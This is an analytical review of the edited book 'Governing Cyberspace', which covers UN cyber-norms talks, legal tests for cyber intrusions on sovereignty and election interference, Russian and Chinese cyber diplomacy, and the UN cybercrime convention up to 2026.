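# "Governing Cyberspace: Behavior, Power, and Diplomacy", a book edited by Broeders and van den Berg

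## The book, its reception and its editors' argument

*Governing Cyberspace: Behavior, Power, and Diplomacy* is an open-access academic book about international cyber security. It covers the spying, sabotage and propaganda that governments carry out or sponsor against one another online, and the laws, agreements and diplomatic habits that might limit them. Dennis Broeders and Bibi van den Berg (2020) edited the book and wrote the introduction, and eighteen other authors wrote the remaining thirteen chapters. Much of the discussion concerns cyber norms, which are shared expectations about how states and other actors should behave in cyberspace. These norms are usually not legally binding, and how much they restrain anyone is a recurring question throughout the book.

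### Origin and reception

The chapters grew out of papers for a conference held in The Hague on 5–7 November 2018, the first organised by the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, a research programme at Leiden University. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs funded the programme, and the university paid for the book's open-access publication. When the book came out, Broeders was an associate professor of security and technology at Leiden and an academic adviser to the Dutch delegation in UN talks on cybersecurity. Van den Berg was Leiden's professor of cybersecurity governance and a member of the council that advises the Dutch cabinet on cybersecurity.

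Some of the contributors had also worked in the diplomacy they describe. Liisi Adamson had advised the Estonian delegation to the UN talks, and Steven Hill and Nadia Marsan were lawyers on NATO's staff. They know the institutions first-hand, mostly from the Western side.

The editors divided the book into three parts. The first five chapters cover international law and Russian and Chinese diplomacy. The next five are about power, with subjects including NATO, the Gulf states and intelligence agencies. The last three cover companies and civil society, two of them focusing on Microsoft, which has campaigned for its own cyber norms.

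No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book. The published verdicts are two endorsements that the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) printed with its announcement of the book. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations recommended it for university courses, and Myriam Dunn Cavelty of ETH Zürich praised its attention to bureaucracies and to actors beyond the state. These are weak evidence of influence, because endorsements are advertising and two of the book's authors worked at the centre. There is better evidence that the book is available. The French defence ministry's digital library lists it, and OAPEN, a library of open-access books, entered a new record of it in April 2026.

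### The talks at the United Nations

The diplomacy that the book discusses began in 1998, when Russia brought a resolution on information technology and international security to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. Russia wanted a treaty to ban "information weapons", warning that their effects could be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its partners, a loose and mostly Western group known as the "like-minded" states, did not want a treaty. They hold that existing international law already covers what states do online. In 2004 a Group of Governmental Experts (the UN GGE), a small closed group of states, took up the subject, but its first round ended without agreement.

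Adamson, who tells this history in the book's second chapter, dates wider interest to the spring of 2007, when attackers flooded the systems of Estonia's government and banks with traffic until several vital services stopped. Suspicion fell on Russia. Two years later the Obama administration ended the deadlock. It was willing to talk about responsible behaviour, though it still refused to negotiate a treaty, and three agreed reports followed. The experts listed the main threats in 2010, and in 2013 they agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace.

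The next group was supposed to say *how* the law applies, but its members read the law so differently that they turned to something easier. In 2015 they recommended eleven voluntary norms, in a section separate from the one on law. Under one of these norms, a state should not breach its legal obligations by intentionally damaging another state's critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Adamson points out that many of the eleven restate existing law.

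The next round broke down in 2017. The American delegate blamed governments that would not say how the law of armed conflict and the rules on state responsibility apply online. Cuba objected that applying the law of war to cyberspace would legitimise it as a battlefield. Commentators declared the norms process over, but in November 2018 the General Assembly restarted it with two resolutions. The American resolution created a new GGE with twenty-five members, and the Russian one created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on much the same subject, which any member state could join. Many governments voted for both. Russian diplomats presented their proposal as an end to "club agreements", although Russia, as a permanent member of the Security Council, had always been guaranteed a seat on the GGE.

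### What a norm is and how it takes hold

The editors take their definition of a norm from the political scientist Peter Katzenstein, who calls it "a collective expectation for the proper behaviour of actors with a given identity". A community has to hold the expectation, and because it concerns proper behaviour, members can reproach one another for a breach even where nobody has the power to punish it. The norm is also tied to an identity, so a government that follows it does so partly because that is how a responsible state, or a good ally, behaves.

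Broeders and van den Berg explain how norms spread using a model that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. A norm first *emerges* when a norm entrepreneur, an actor that promotes a new norm, tries to persuade others to adopt it. If enough members of the community do, they reach a tipping point and a *cascade* begins, in which others adopt the norm and spread it themselves because they now see it as part of their identity. In the last stage they *internalise* the norm, following it routinely and treating it as the normal standard for judging conduct.

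The editors quote the researcher Tim Maurer's verdict that governments consider the 2015 norms voluntary, define them vaguely and internalise them weakly. The norm on critical infrastructure illustrates this. The experts had agreed on it, and the General Assembly had agreed by consensus that states should be guided by their report, which looks like the start of a cascade. But when hackers attacked the Ukrainian power grid in December 2015, the editors recall, many observers wondered why nobody called it a violation of the norm that states had just adopted.

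Xymena Kurowska, who wrote the book's chapter on Russia, argued in 2019 that the model treats acceptance as a norm's natural endpoint and has no proper place for dispute. In her view, a norm that nobody may contest cannot be legitimate. Finnemore and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis complained that the debate focuses on norms as finished products and overlooks the value of the process that makes them. If they are right, eleven norms that governments often disregard may still be of some use, because they oblige diplomats to keep meeting and to explain their governments' conduct. The editors accept both points. They add that the community in question has no clear boundary, since states regard themselves as its core members while companies and civil society groups increasingly act as if they belong to it too.

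### The editors' argument

For years, Broeders and van den Berg write, most governments treated the Internet with benign neglect while companies and engineers built and ran it. Governments took an interest as the digital economy grew. More recently they have come to see cyberspace as a source of danger, and many have declared it a fifth domain of warfare, after land, sea, air and space. Most of the hostile activity between states there falls short of war, however. Intelligence agencies and proxies (hackers who work on a state's behalf) continually carry out intrusions and sabotage, and the political scientist Lucas Kello coined the word "unpeace" for this lasting hostility.

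Nobody is in overall charge of cyberspace. Companies and engineers govern some parts of it, while states keep military, intelligence and diplomatic matters to themselves. Western governments support this mixture, at least in theory, and call it multistakeholder governance. Russia and China prefer multilateral governance, in which sovereign states make the decisions.

Unpeace is dangerous in part because states can easily misread it. A network owner who finds a foreign intruder may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack, and a wrong guess can start an escalation that neither side wanted. The editors draw here on Ben Buchanan's idea of a "cybersecurity dilemma". They see international law, norms and confidence-building measures as three tools for making state behaviour more predictable.

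Law would be the best of these tools, but the editors give two reasons why it disappoints. First, states cannot agree on how its particular principles apply. Second, the operations that worry them most fall below the threshold of armed attack and are carried out by spies and proxies, whom international law barely regulates. Broeders (2019) had made the second point more bluntly in *Mutually Assured Diplomacy*, suggesting that diplomats who focus on the law of armed conflict may be working on the wrong body of law, since little of what happens in cyberspace is armed conflict. He called the intelligence agencies the elephants in the room because all governments know about them but won't discuss them.

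Norms are the way around this blockage. Confidence-building measures, such as agreed lines of contact between governments, have a narrower use. They let officials check an alarming event before reacting to it. They are useless against a state that wants to escalate because, as the editors remark, nobody will pick up the red telephone.

The editors argue that all states would like rules to bind others but not themselves, and that the strongest have the power to act on this wish. The United States, China and Russia each treat themselves as exceptions. They value ambiguity about what they might do, and they are reluctant to give up a capability when they cannot be sure their rivals will do the same. Smaller states have more to gain from rules, so they tend to be the ones promoting them.

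From here Broeders and van den Berg reach their least comfortable claim, that state practice has set the tone in cyberspace and agreed rules have not. Their examples come from every side:

- mass surveillance by the American National Security Agency
- Chinese economic espionage and Russian digital sabotage
- the build-up of military cyber commands
- Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election

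Such conduct creates expectations even when no one intends it to. When a state draws a red line and a rival crosses it without consequence, other governments notice. New doctrine has a similar effect. The US Department of Defense has committed its cyber forces to "defend forward" and to contest adversaries continuously. The editors, citing the analyst Jason Healey, think this may raise the risk of escalation even if the aim is to lower it.

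The editors' most telling case is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017 and did damage that the journalist Andy Greenberg put at roughly $10 billion. Several governments publicly blamed Russia. The editors observe that none of them was willing to say the operation violated international law, even though the experts had agreed four years earlier that the law applies online and the norm on critical infrastructure was two years old. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two legal scholars whom the editors cite, found that governments making other public accusations also mentioned international law only in the most general terms. The editors' account of power suggests that governments held back because naming the rule Russia broke would mean accepting a limit on their own hackers.

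Broeders and van den Berg still conclude that a rules-based order, based primarily on international law and, to a certain degree, on norms, is the most promising route to stability. They argue that law does not always prevent hostilities, but it gives others a benchmark for judging breaches and calling them out.

NotPetya is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A benchmark works only if somebody applies it, and if practice makes norms, states can also learn from repeated silence what they may get away with. In effect, the editors defend rules as the least bad option, because "defending forward" carries the risk of misreading that they describe and confidence-building measures fail against deliberate attack. They may well be right, but the introduction contains little direct evidence that a rule ever stopped a cyber operation. Smaller states, including the Netherlands, also have the most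 reason to like the editors' conclusion.

### Mutually Assured Diplomacy

The introduction closes with a forecast that Broeders first published in October 2019. Two UN groups were then working on the same questions, one favored by Washington and the other by Moscow. Broeders wrote that the world had entered a state of "Mutually Assured Diplomacy", a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. He thought it more than likely that both groups would produce a result or both would fail, because if one camp made the other's group fail, the other would respond in kind.

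The GGE and the OEWG each finished in 2021 with a consensus report, according to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). The forecast was therefore right, but this is weak support for the theory behind it. Broeders had left open which of the two outcomes would occur, and since both groups succeeded, nobody had reason to retaliate. A simpler explanation fits just as well. Each camp wanted the group it had sponsored to succeed, and neither had to give up much, because the list of agreed norms stayed at eleven.

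Later events are a better test because the rivalry between forums ended. In 2020, before either group had reported, the General Assembly decided to convene a second OEWG, which ran from 2021 to 2025 under Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. No seventh GGE followed. With a single forum, an aggrieved camp had no parallel process to derail. The group worked by consensus, so any member could still block the outcome, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave governments enough reason to fall out. They nevertheless agreed on three annual reports and, on 11 July 2025, a final one. Agreement evidently did not depend on the balance between two tracks that Broeders had described.

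The states agreed mostly on practical mechanisms. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), drew on 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers. Confidence-building was among the areas where they saw the most concrete progress, above all a worldwide directory of contact points through which governments can reach one another. Some states wanted to carry out the existing norms, while others wanted new or legally binding ones. The states all repeated that international law applies, but they did not settle how it applies to sovereignty, the use of force or non-intervention, the rule against coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide.

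The GGE failed over this issue in 2017, and there has been only a little progress since. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states that have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members.

Outside observers have been guarded about the result. In *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital calls the final consensus a major achievement but raises serious concerns about what was given up to reach it. Paul Meyer, an adviser to the peace organisation ICT4Peace, writes in *Global Cyber Security* (2026) that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to devise norms, a view close to the editors' own in 2020.

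The second OEWG's main legacy is a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. States elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador to chair it at an opening session in March. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia did not oppose her but complained about the procedure that had approved her candidacy in advance. The forum runs in five-year cycles, each ending with a review conference. Global Partners Digital (2026) describes two week-long sessions a year, one for the full membership and one for thematic work.

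The first full session took place in New York on 20–24 July 2026. Two thematic groups will continue the work, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and the other on the skills and institutions that states need to protect it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists their meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

At the July session, governments argued about who else may attend, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Some states had objected to particular organisations that applied to take part. Other governments protested that this shut out expertise, while defenders replied that objecting is allowed under the agreed rules and keeps politics out of the discussion. The rules UNODA has published do allow objections. Non-governmental organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council need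 only give notice that they wish to attend. Any other body, such as a company or university, may attend if no state objects. If a state does object, the chair may consult for up to three months, after which the applicant needs the consent of every member. Those admitted may speak and submit papers, but only states negotiate and decide.

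## The case that existing law can govern states' cyber operations

The 2013 UN agreement that international law applies in cyberspace did not settle which operations the law forbids. This matters because a state that suffers an unlawful operation may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, to make the offender stop. If the operation was hostile but lawful, the victim can respond only with unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions. Several lawyers who wrote for the book think existing rules, some decades old, can determine whether an operation is lawful in more cases than governments have been willing to say.

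### Norms and law on two scales

Adamson objects that diplomats presented the eleven voluntary norms of 2015 as an alternative to law. She thinks norms and law differ in degree, and she places both along the same two scales.

Norms vary in how strongly they bind states. The most binding are treaties and customary law, which consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it. A state that breaks a treaty or customary rule is legally responsible. Voluntary norms are the least binding, and breaking one brings only political consequences such as public criticism. "Soft law", whose legal weight is uncertain, lies in between. Adamson thinks political consequences can sometimes work better than legal remedies, because international law tightly restricts those remedies. A norm can also become more binding if states keep repeating and following it.

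The other scale is precision. A specific rule defines what a state must do, while a general standard sets a goal and lets the state judge how to reach it. For example, a speed limit is a rule and "drive carefully" is a standard.

One of the 2015 norms asks states not to knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norm is voluntary, so it ranks lowest on the scale of bindingness, but it closely follows a legal duty that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, recognised in 1949 in the *Corfu Channel* case between Britain and Albania. It is a standard on the scale of precision, as it does not specify how hard a government must look for hackers on its servers or how quickly it must act on a complaint. Adamson thinks adding a reference to information technology made the old duty only marginally more useful.

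States have since moved this norm slightly along both scales. The African Union's common position for its 55 members (2024) and the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) treat it as a legal obligation, which lawyers call due diligence. They limit the obligation to what a state can feasibly do once it knows, or should know, of the wrongful activity. The EU adds that no state has to monitor all its networks in advance.

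Adamson argues that standards depend on trust, because each party has to rely on the others' judgement. Where trust is low and the problem recurs often, specific rules work better. Trust between the major cyber powers is low and hostile operations are frequent, so by her reasoning states need rules. But she finds no political will to draw red lines, partly because the technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what a rule would have to cover. Like the editors, she thinks some governments prefer ambiguity. Adamson explains well why the 2015 norms are weak but says less about how to strengthen them. Other contributors start from rules that already bind states and try to make those more precise.

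### Interference in elections

Nicholas Tsagourias examines the rule of non-intervention. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ set two conditions for unlawful intervention. The interference must concern a matter the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and it must be coercive. Lawyers have traditionally taken coercion to mean compelling a government to act against its will.

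On this traditional test, Tsagourias considers the 2007 attacks on Estonia an unlawful intervention if Russia was responsible and meant to make Estonia change a decision. The attacks came after the Estonian government decided, against Moscow's wishes, to move a Soviet-era statue. The 2014 hack of Sony was not an intervention, because the victim was a private company and nobody was trying to make the US government do anything.

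The American election of 2016 is a harder case. Russian operatives stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, published them and spread disinformation. Choosing a president is plainly a matter for the United States, but most commentators found no coercion. British and American government lawyers had described manipulating an election's result or preventing a vote as clear violations, and the published intelligence did not show that Russia had done either.

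Tsagourias regards this as a gap in the law and proposes two changes. He would extend the rule's protection beyond the government to the people who choose it. He argues that a government's will is free only if the voters formed theirs freely. He relies on self-determination, a people's right to decide its political future without outside interference, which in his view continues after the people has its own state.

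Tsagourias would also define coercion as control. *Oppenheim's International Law*, a classic treatise, describes intervention as depriving a state of control over the matter in question. He argues that a foreign government can do this without threats, by leaving the target no real choice or by manipulating what it wants. One of his examples is the use of deepfakes to discredit politicians during a campaign.

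Under the new test, the attacks on Estonia still count as intervention. The attackers never gained control of the decision about the statue, but Tsagourias counts failed attempts too. The Sony hack still doesn't count, unless someone could show that the hackers were using the company to steer American political choices. The 2016 operation didn't count under the old test but does under the new one. Russia interfered with how Americans made up their minds, and Tsagourias concludes that the operation met both conditions.

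Governments try to influence foreign opinion all the time, so a test this broad needs some way to separate persuasion from control. Tsagourias relies mainly on intent. The foreign state must have designed its operation to take control of a sovereign matter through false or misleading information. True information can also count if the state mixes it with falsehoods or puts it in a fabricated context. Governments rarely admit to such plans, but he thinks investigators can infer intent from an operation's target, timing, methods and scale. For 2016, he cites the American indictments of Russian operatives, which described a widespread and systematic campaign.

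The victim does not have to know about the manipulation while it is happening. It needs to know only to make a legal claim or take countermeasures, which it may do long afterwards. This is sensible, because otherwise a state could make an operation lawful by hiding it well enough.

Tsagourias also requires the interference to be severe. He would judge severity by the importance of the values at stake, the consequences and the number of people affected. He concedes that no tool can measure how interference changed people's votes. Researchers can estimate how many people saw a post, but many of those people may have ignored it or already agreed with it.

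This objection is a bigger problem for his theory than for the traditional one, because he defines coercion as control. If nobody can show that Russia changed how Americans voted, it is hard to argue that Russia controlled the outcome. He can answer that an unsuccessful attempt still breaks the rule. But then the severity requirement matters little, and the case depends almost entirely on intent, which the accused state will deny.

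The theory also leaves open who may invoke it. Tsagourias quotes a Chinese statement against using information technology to undermine other countries' "political, economic, and social stability". A government with that view could describe unwelcome foreign reporting as intervention. He also asks whether a cyber campaign to overthrow a dictator would be lawful, but does not decide. It might be lawful under an argument based on the free will of the people, but each government would then judge for itself which of its rivals are dictatorships.

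### When an intrusion violates sovereignty

Many cyber operations do not coerce anyone. An agency that reads a foreign ministry's mail, or hides software in a power grid for later use, may not want anything from that government yet. Whether it has broken the law depends on whether sovereignty is itself a rule. Some lawyers think it is, and that a state can violate it directly, while others see it only as the principle from which rules such as non-intervention derive.

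The British government takes the narrower view that no separate rule of sovereignty restricts cyber operations that fall short of intervention, as its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018. As Przemysław Roguski recounts, American lawyers who share this view argue that states have always spied on one another's territory and that international law does not forbid espionage as such. They add that territorial rights vary with the setting, since satellites may pass over any country but foreign fighter jets may not, and that states have yet to develop comparable rules for cyberspace. They also worry that, because attackers work through servers in many countries, a strict rule would stop defenders from pursuing them there.

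Roguski answers with court decisions. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless some rule permits it. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ found that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing mines from its waters, even though Albania had badly neglected its own duties. These rulings are strong evidence that the rule exists, but they are less helpful in deciding what counts as exercising power when the officers involved never leave their own country.

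The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts sovereignty as a rule and judges violations mainly by their effects. A remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that forces the owner to repair or replace equipment. The experts who wrote the manual could not agree on whether milder effects also count. Separately, an operation violates sovereignty if it interferes with or usurps inherently governmental functions.

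Roguski thinks this puts too much weight on damage. An aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Waiting for effects also leaves the victim without a remedy for too long. Intruders often begin by installing a small program that lets them return and waits for instructions, and decide only later whether to steal data or destroy it. Breaking in is already a crime under many countries' domestic law, but if it isn't also a breach of international law, the victim has no right to take countermeasures until the harm is done.

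Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and Roguski bases his test for violations of sovereignty on integrity. Under this test, a state violates another's sovereignty when it damages, deletes, alters or suppresses data on a computer in the other state. Planting malware meets the test, but scanning a network from outside or getting in with a password obtained by deception does not.

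In September 2019, France's defence ministry went further, declaring that any penetration of French computer systems by a foreign state may violate French sovereignty. Iran has taken a similar view of unlawful intrusions, according to the CyberLaw Toolkit, a public database of national positions.

Two hypothetical cases show how much these tests differ. In one, a foreign agency hides malware in a power station's control computers and leaves it dormant. In the other, the agency uses a stolen password to read files on a server and changes nothing.

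| Test | Dormant malware in a power station | Files read with a stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| No separate rule (United Kingdom, 2018) | No violation | No violation |
| Damage or loss of function (Tallinn Manual, 2017) | No agreed violation until it impairs the system | No agreed violation |
| Interference with integrity (Roguski) | Violation | No violation |
| Any penetration (France, 2019) | Violation | Violation |

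The power station example best supports Roguski's approach. It makes little sense to call the intrusion lawful until the power fails, because engineers who find the malware may need months to work out what it is for. Analysts needed months to do this with Stuxnet, the program that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility.

He welcomes the French declaration as support and calls its test similar to his own. Both tests give the same result for the power station, but France would also forbid reading the files, which he deliberately leaves out of his test. The tests therefore differ on espionage, the most common reason for breaking into a foreign network.

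In practice, Roguski's test leaves little room for spying. An agency that wants to watch a network for months will often install a program to keep its access, which alters the system. Much ordinary spying would therefore be unlawful under his test, and nearly all remote spying would be unlawful under the French one. Roguski does not address this consequence, although it weakens his claim to be describing existing law. Customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and states spy in this way constantly. He could reply that they do so in secret and seldom claim a right to it, so their spying breaks the rule without disproving it. But he recommends his test because it would make conduct more predictable, and a rule that every capable state routinely breaks would not do that.

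Denial-of-service attacks present the opposite problem. An attacker can make a server unavailable by flooding it with traffic, without breaking into it or changing any stored data. Roguski says explicitly that he focuses on integrity rather than availability, though he also refers to "interference" and to suppressing data, which might include making it unreachable. Read strictly, his test would not cover the attacks that shut down Estonian services in 2007, even though it would cover malware that never did anything. The French definition of a cyberattack avoids this gap by including availability.

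### What NATO can add

These interpretations have little effect until governments adopt them, and the NATO lawyers Steven Hill and Nadia Marsan think the alliance can help. "NATO does not set norms, states do," they write, but its members consult every day and issue joint declarations at summits, which can help an idea spread from a small group of experts to general acceptance. In 2014, for example, NATO's leaders endorsed the UN experts' 2013 finding. Hill and Marsan see common ground among the allies on the rule of law, restraint, resilient networks and mutual assistance. They add that military exercises let officials try out legal positions on imaginary attacks, though usually in secret.

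NATO's members have become more willing to state their views on international law in cyberspace. By early 2026, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery, 17 had published national positions, ten more were covered only by the EU's declaration, and five had published nothing. But despite regular consultation, the United Kingdom and France hold opposite positions on sovereignty, the question where a common view would matter most.

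### Where states have come down

Most states have rejected the British view that sovereignty is not a separate rule of international law, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The African Union and the Council of the European Union, which together represent more than eighty countries, both hold that violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself.

They do not agree on what counts as a violation. The African Union regards any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another's territory as unlawful, however little harm it does. It argues that a minimum threshold of harm would favour the most powerful states, because technical capabilities are so unequal. *Corfu Channel* has a similar warning about rights that only the strong could use. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) welcomes the African Union's position as a rejection of the Tallinn Manual's approach,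 because under that position even harmless spying breaches sovereignty.

In its declaration, the Council of the European Union repeated the Manual's two grounds, territorial integrity and governmental functions, without saying how much harm is necessary. This allowed France to join a common text with Germany and the Netherlands, which, according to the CyberLaw Toolkit, have endorsed the Manual's approach. The declaration also leaves each member free to keep its own national position, so the hardest question, how much harm is necessary, remains unresolved.

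The most interesting change on coercion came from Britain. In May 2022 Braverman, the next attorney general to address the subject, repeated in *International Law in Future Frontiers* that there is no separate rule of sovereignty, but she widened the idea of intervention. In her view, an operation can be coercive if it deprives a state of "freedom of control" over matters it may decide for itself, even if nobody can name a specific act the state was forced into. This is close to Tsagourias's definition of coercion as control. Her examples include disabling hospital computers, cutting off power to homes and disrupting a state's ability to raise taxes.

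This wider rule lets Britain condemn many of the operations that other governments would call violations of sovereignty. Planting the dormant malware or stealing the password would still normally be lawful, which suits Britain because it has capable intelligence services and an offensive cyber force.

Braverman did not extend the rule to operations that influence voters' opinions. Her election examples were tampering with the vote count and preventing people from registering to vote, and she described influencing other countries as a routine and legitimate part of international relations. The Russian operation of 2016 would probably still not break the rule under her test.

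The African Union goes further in some respects. It defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain a foreign state's will, lists information among the possible means, and says coercion need not succeed or remove all choice. This definition supports Tsagourias on failed attempts, but it refers to the will of the state, not that of the voters. The Council of the European Union stays closer to tradition, saying that coercion "could mean" compelling a state to take or abandon a course of action.

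Governments continue to publish their views, including Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea in 2025 (CADE, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*). In July 2026 the EU's diplomatic service told the new UN forum that over 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively, and that international law was "fit for purpose" (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026). That figure is much higher than Khotcholava's count of 37 because it includes the members of the African Union and the EU. It is good evidence that states accept that the law applies, but much weaker evidence that they agree on what it forbids. For example, the African Union holds that a foreign agent who reads a ministry's files with a stolen password breaks international law, the UK holds that the agent normally does not, and the EU has left its members to decide for themselves.

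## The case that power and rival ideas of sovereignty decide the rules

Governments can accept that international law applies online and still want different things from it. Kurowska argues in *What Does Russia Want in Cyber Diplomacy?* that Russian and Western diplomats often use the same words but have different international orders in mind. If she is right, clearer legal drafting will not resolve their disagreement. Other contributors find a similar conflict between China and the United States. In their accounts, the rules depend mostly on which governments can promote their own idea of order and how much their rivals will tolerate.

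### What Russia wants

Kurowska argues that Russia wants respect and, in time, a treaty. Russia tried to join the Western-led order in the early 1990s, failed, and has wanted its standing back ever since. At a Security Council session in April 2017, its acting representative told his British colleague, "Look at me!" Many looked away in embarrassment, but his superiors commended him. The treaty would cover "international information security", but Western governments refuse to negotiate one, so official Russian policy is only to "create conditions" for it.

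Cyber diplomacy suits both aims because Russia can play two parts in it, which Kurowska calls spoiler and savior. Its diplomats describe digital technology as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons, and one of them, Andrey Krutskikh, has spoken of a new Cuban missile crisis. They then present Russia as the responsible power that will help prevent the catastrophe. The nuclear comparison also recalls a time when Moscow and Washington dealt with each other as equals. Unlike nuclear weapons, states use hacking all the time, and every new attack or scandal, presumably including Russia's own attacks, supports the Russian claim that cyberspace lacks rules.

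Western governments mostly want to protect networks and the data on them, while the Russian doctrine of information security also covers content, because Russian officials believe foreign ideas can weaken a government. After the Arab Spring and the Russian protests of 2012, the Kremlin grew more worried about citizens organising online. A law in force since November 2019 requires telecom firms to install equipment that can send all Russian traffic through exchange points the state approves or manages. Its official purpose is to keep the network running if Russia loses its connection to the rest of the Internet.

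Russia's view of law explains why it wants norms to become binding. Voluntary norms work best in a community that shares values and can use them to settle each case. Russian officials regard such a community as a Western club that would interpret every norm in its own favour. They think international law should regulate dealings between states with different political systems without judging those systems, and that this requires a formal treaty. A treaty might also restrain the United States, which is much of its appeal to Russia. The position is self-serving, but Adamson, who does not share Russia's aims, also thinks specific rules work better than loose standards where trust is low.

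Russian diplomats also promise to "democratize" international relations, and warn developing countries about Western "cyber neocolonialism". Kurowska thinks "democratizing" really means shared rule by great powers. Russian doctrine favours a multipolar world, in which at least three centres of power can block arrangements that threaten their main interests. Influence would pass from Washington to a small group including Moscow and Beijing, and small states would be useful mainly for their votes. Russia's record at the UN supports her reading. It was content with the closed GGE while it could advance its goals there, and supported an open group only when it no longer could.

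She doubted that Russia could steer the forum it had created. A meeting of every UN member is a poor place for great powers to make private deals, and an equal seat does little for a state that wants to stand above most others. In November 2019, Russia put forward a resolution on the two groups after little consultation. This divided the West, with the EU abstaining and Switzerland, which chaired the OEWG, voting in favour, but it also ended the generally good atmosphere of the OEWG's first months. The open format later became permanent, as Russia wished, without producing the binding treaty it wanted.

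Kurowska warns liberal states against dismissing Russian diplomacy as hypocrisy. She thinks it is hypocritical, but that its complaint about unequal power is genuine and shared by many governments outside the West. The like-minded states initially wanted the OEWG only to help carry out norms that the GGE had written, which made them look like defenders of privilege. She sees Russian diplomacy as a threat to liberal values more than to security, and thinks liberal states should respond with a better offer that puts individual rights at the centre and gives other countries a real part in decisions. She says little about what that would mean in a negotiation.

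Status is also hard to test as an explanation, because almost anything a government does can be attributed to a wish for respect. A useful test is a case in which Russia could have had the prestige without the substance.

### The UN cybercrime convention

The Council of Europe adopted the older treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, in 2001, and 82 countries have joined it. Russia helped prepare it but was the only member of the council that never signed. It objected to a clause on access to data across borders, which it considered a breach of sovereignty. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), a former official of the committee on the convention says the Russians misread the clause.

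In 2016 Russia presented its own draft convention at a forum for security services in St Petersburg. Three years later the General Assembly set up a negotiating committee proposed by Russia and 17 co-sponsors (Digital Watch, *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*). The assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in 2025. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) compares the convention with the older treaty. Members promise to help one another collect electronic evidence and seize the proceeds of crime. They must also be able to arrange the interception of a particular user's traffic when another member asks.

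Russia had wanted the convention to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the treaty mainly covers offences such as hacking and fraud. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reports that, at the last round of talks, the Russian delegation complained that the draft was not the comprehensive convention the committee was supposed to write. Negotiators weakened the human rights provisions, but according to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*, the provisions survived because the EU, Australia, Canada, Mexico and others refused to accept further changes. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that Russia earned diplomatic credit as the sponsor but failed to get a squarely authoritarian convention, and that countries between the two camps gained influence.

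This supports Kurowska's doubt about open forums. It supports her account of status only in part, because Russia evidently wants substantive rules as well as the credit. Russia plans to ratify the convention with reservations, and before the text was final it led a group of states that wanted a supplementary protocol with more crimes. The committee now has a mandate to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", along with a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm online. China's draft includes online gambling and deliberately spreading false information with AI.

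The arguments for the protocol follow the pattern Kurowska described. In August 2026 Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the protocol was necessary to stop terrorists from using new technology, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности* (2026). Yet Russian authorities protect criminal hackers who work in the regime's interest, as an analysis in Just Security points out. The same analysis argues that Russia is interested in such treaties because its many proposals on "information security" since 2000 have been offshoots of its domestic policies.

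Neither the convention nor the protocol binds anyone yet. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the convention had 96 signatories in early December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States had not signed. *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* (Digital Watch) reports that governments disagree in early submissions over whether the protocol should keep to classical cybercrime or add offences based on content. The EU would accept only clearly defined offences specific to computers, and the United Kingdom wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap. Governments also have to agree on rules of procedure first, according to the research network Global Initiative. They failed to in January 2026 because they disagreed over how far civil society groups should take part, and the committee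 meets again in January 2027.

### Chinese cyber sovereignty

China has spent two decades building control over its own part of the Internet without waiting for a treaty, and it defends that control abroad as "cyber sovereignty". Xi Jinping defined the term in 2015 as a state's right to choose its own online development, regulation and policies, and to take part in international governance as an equal.

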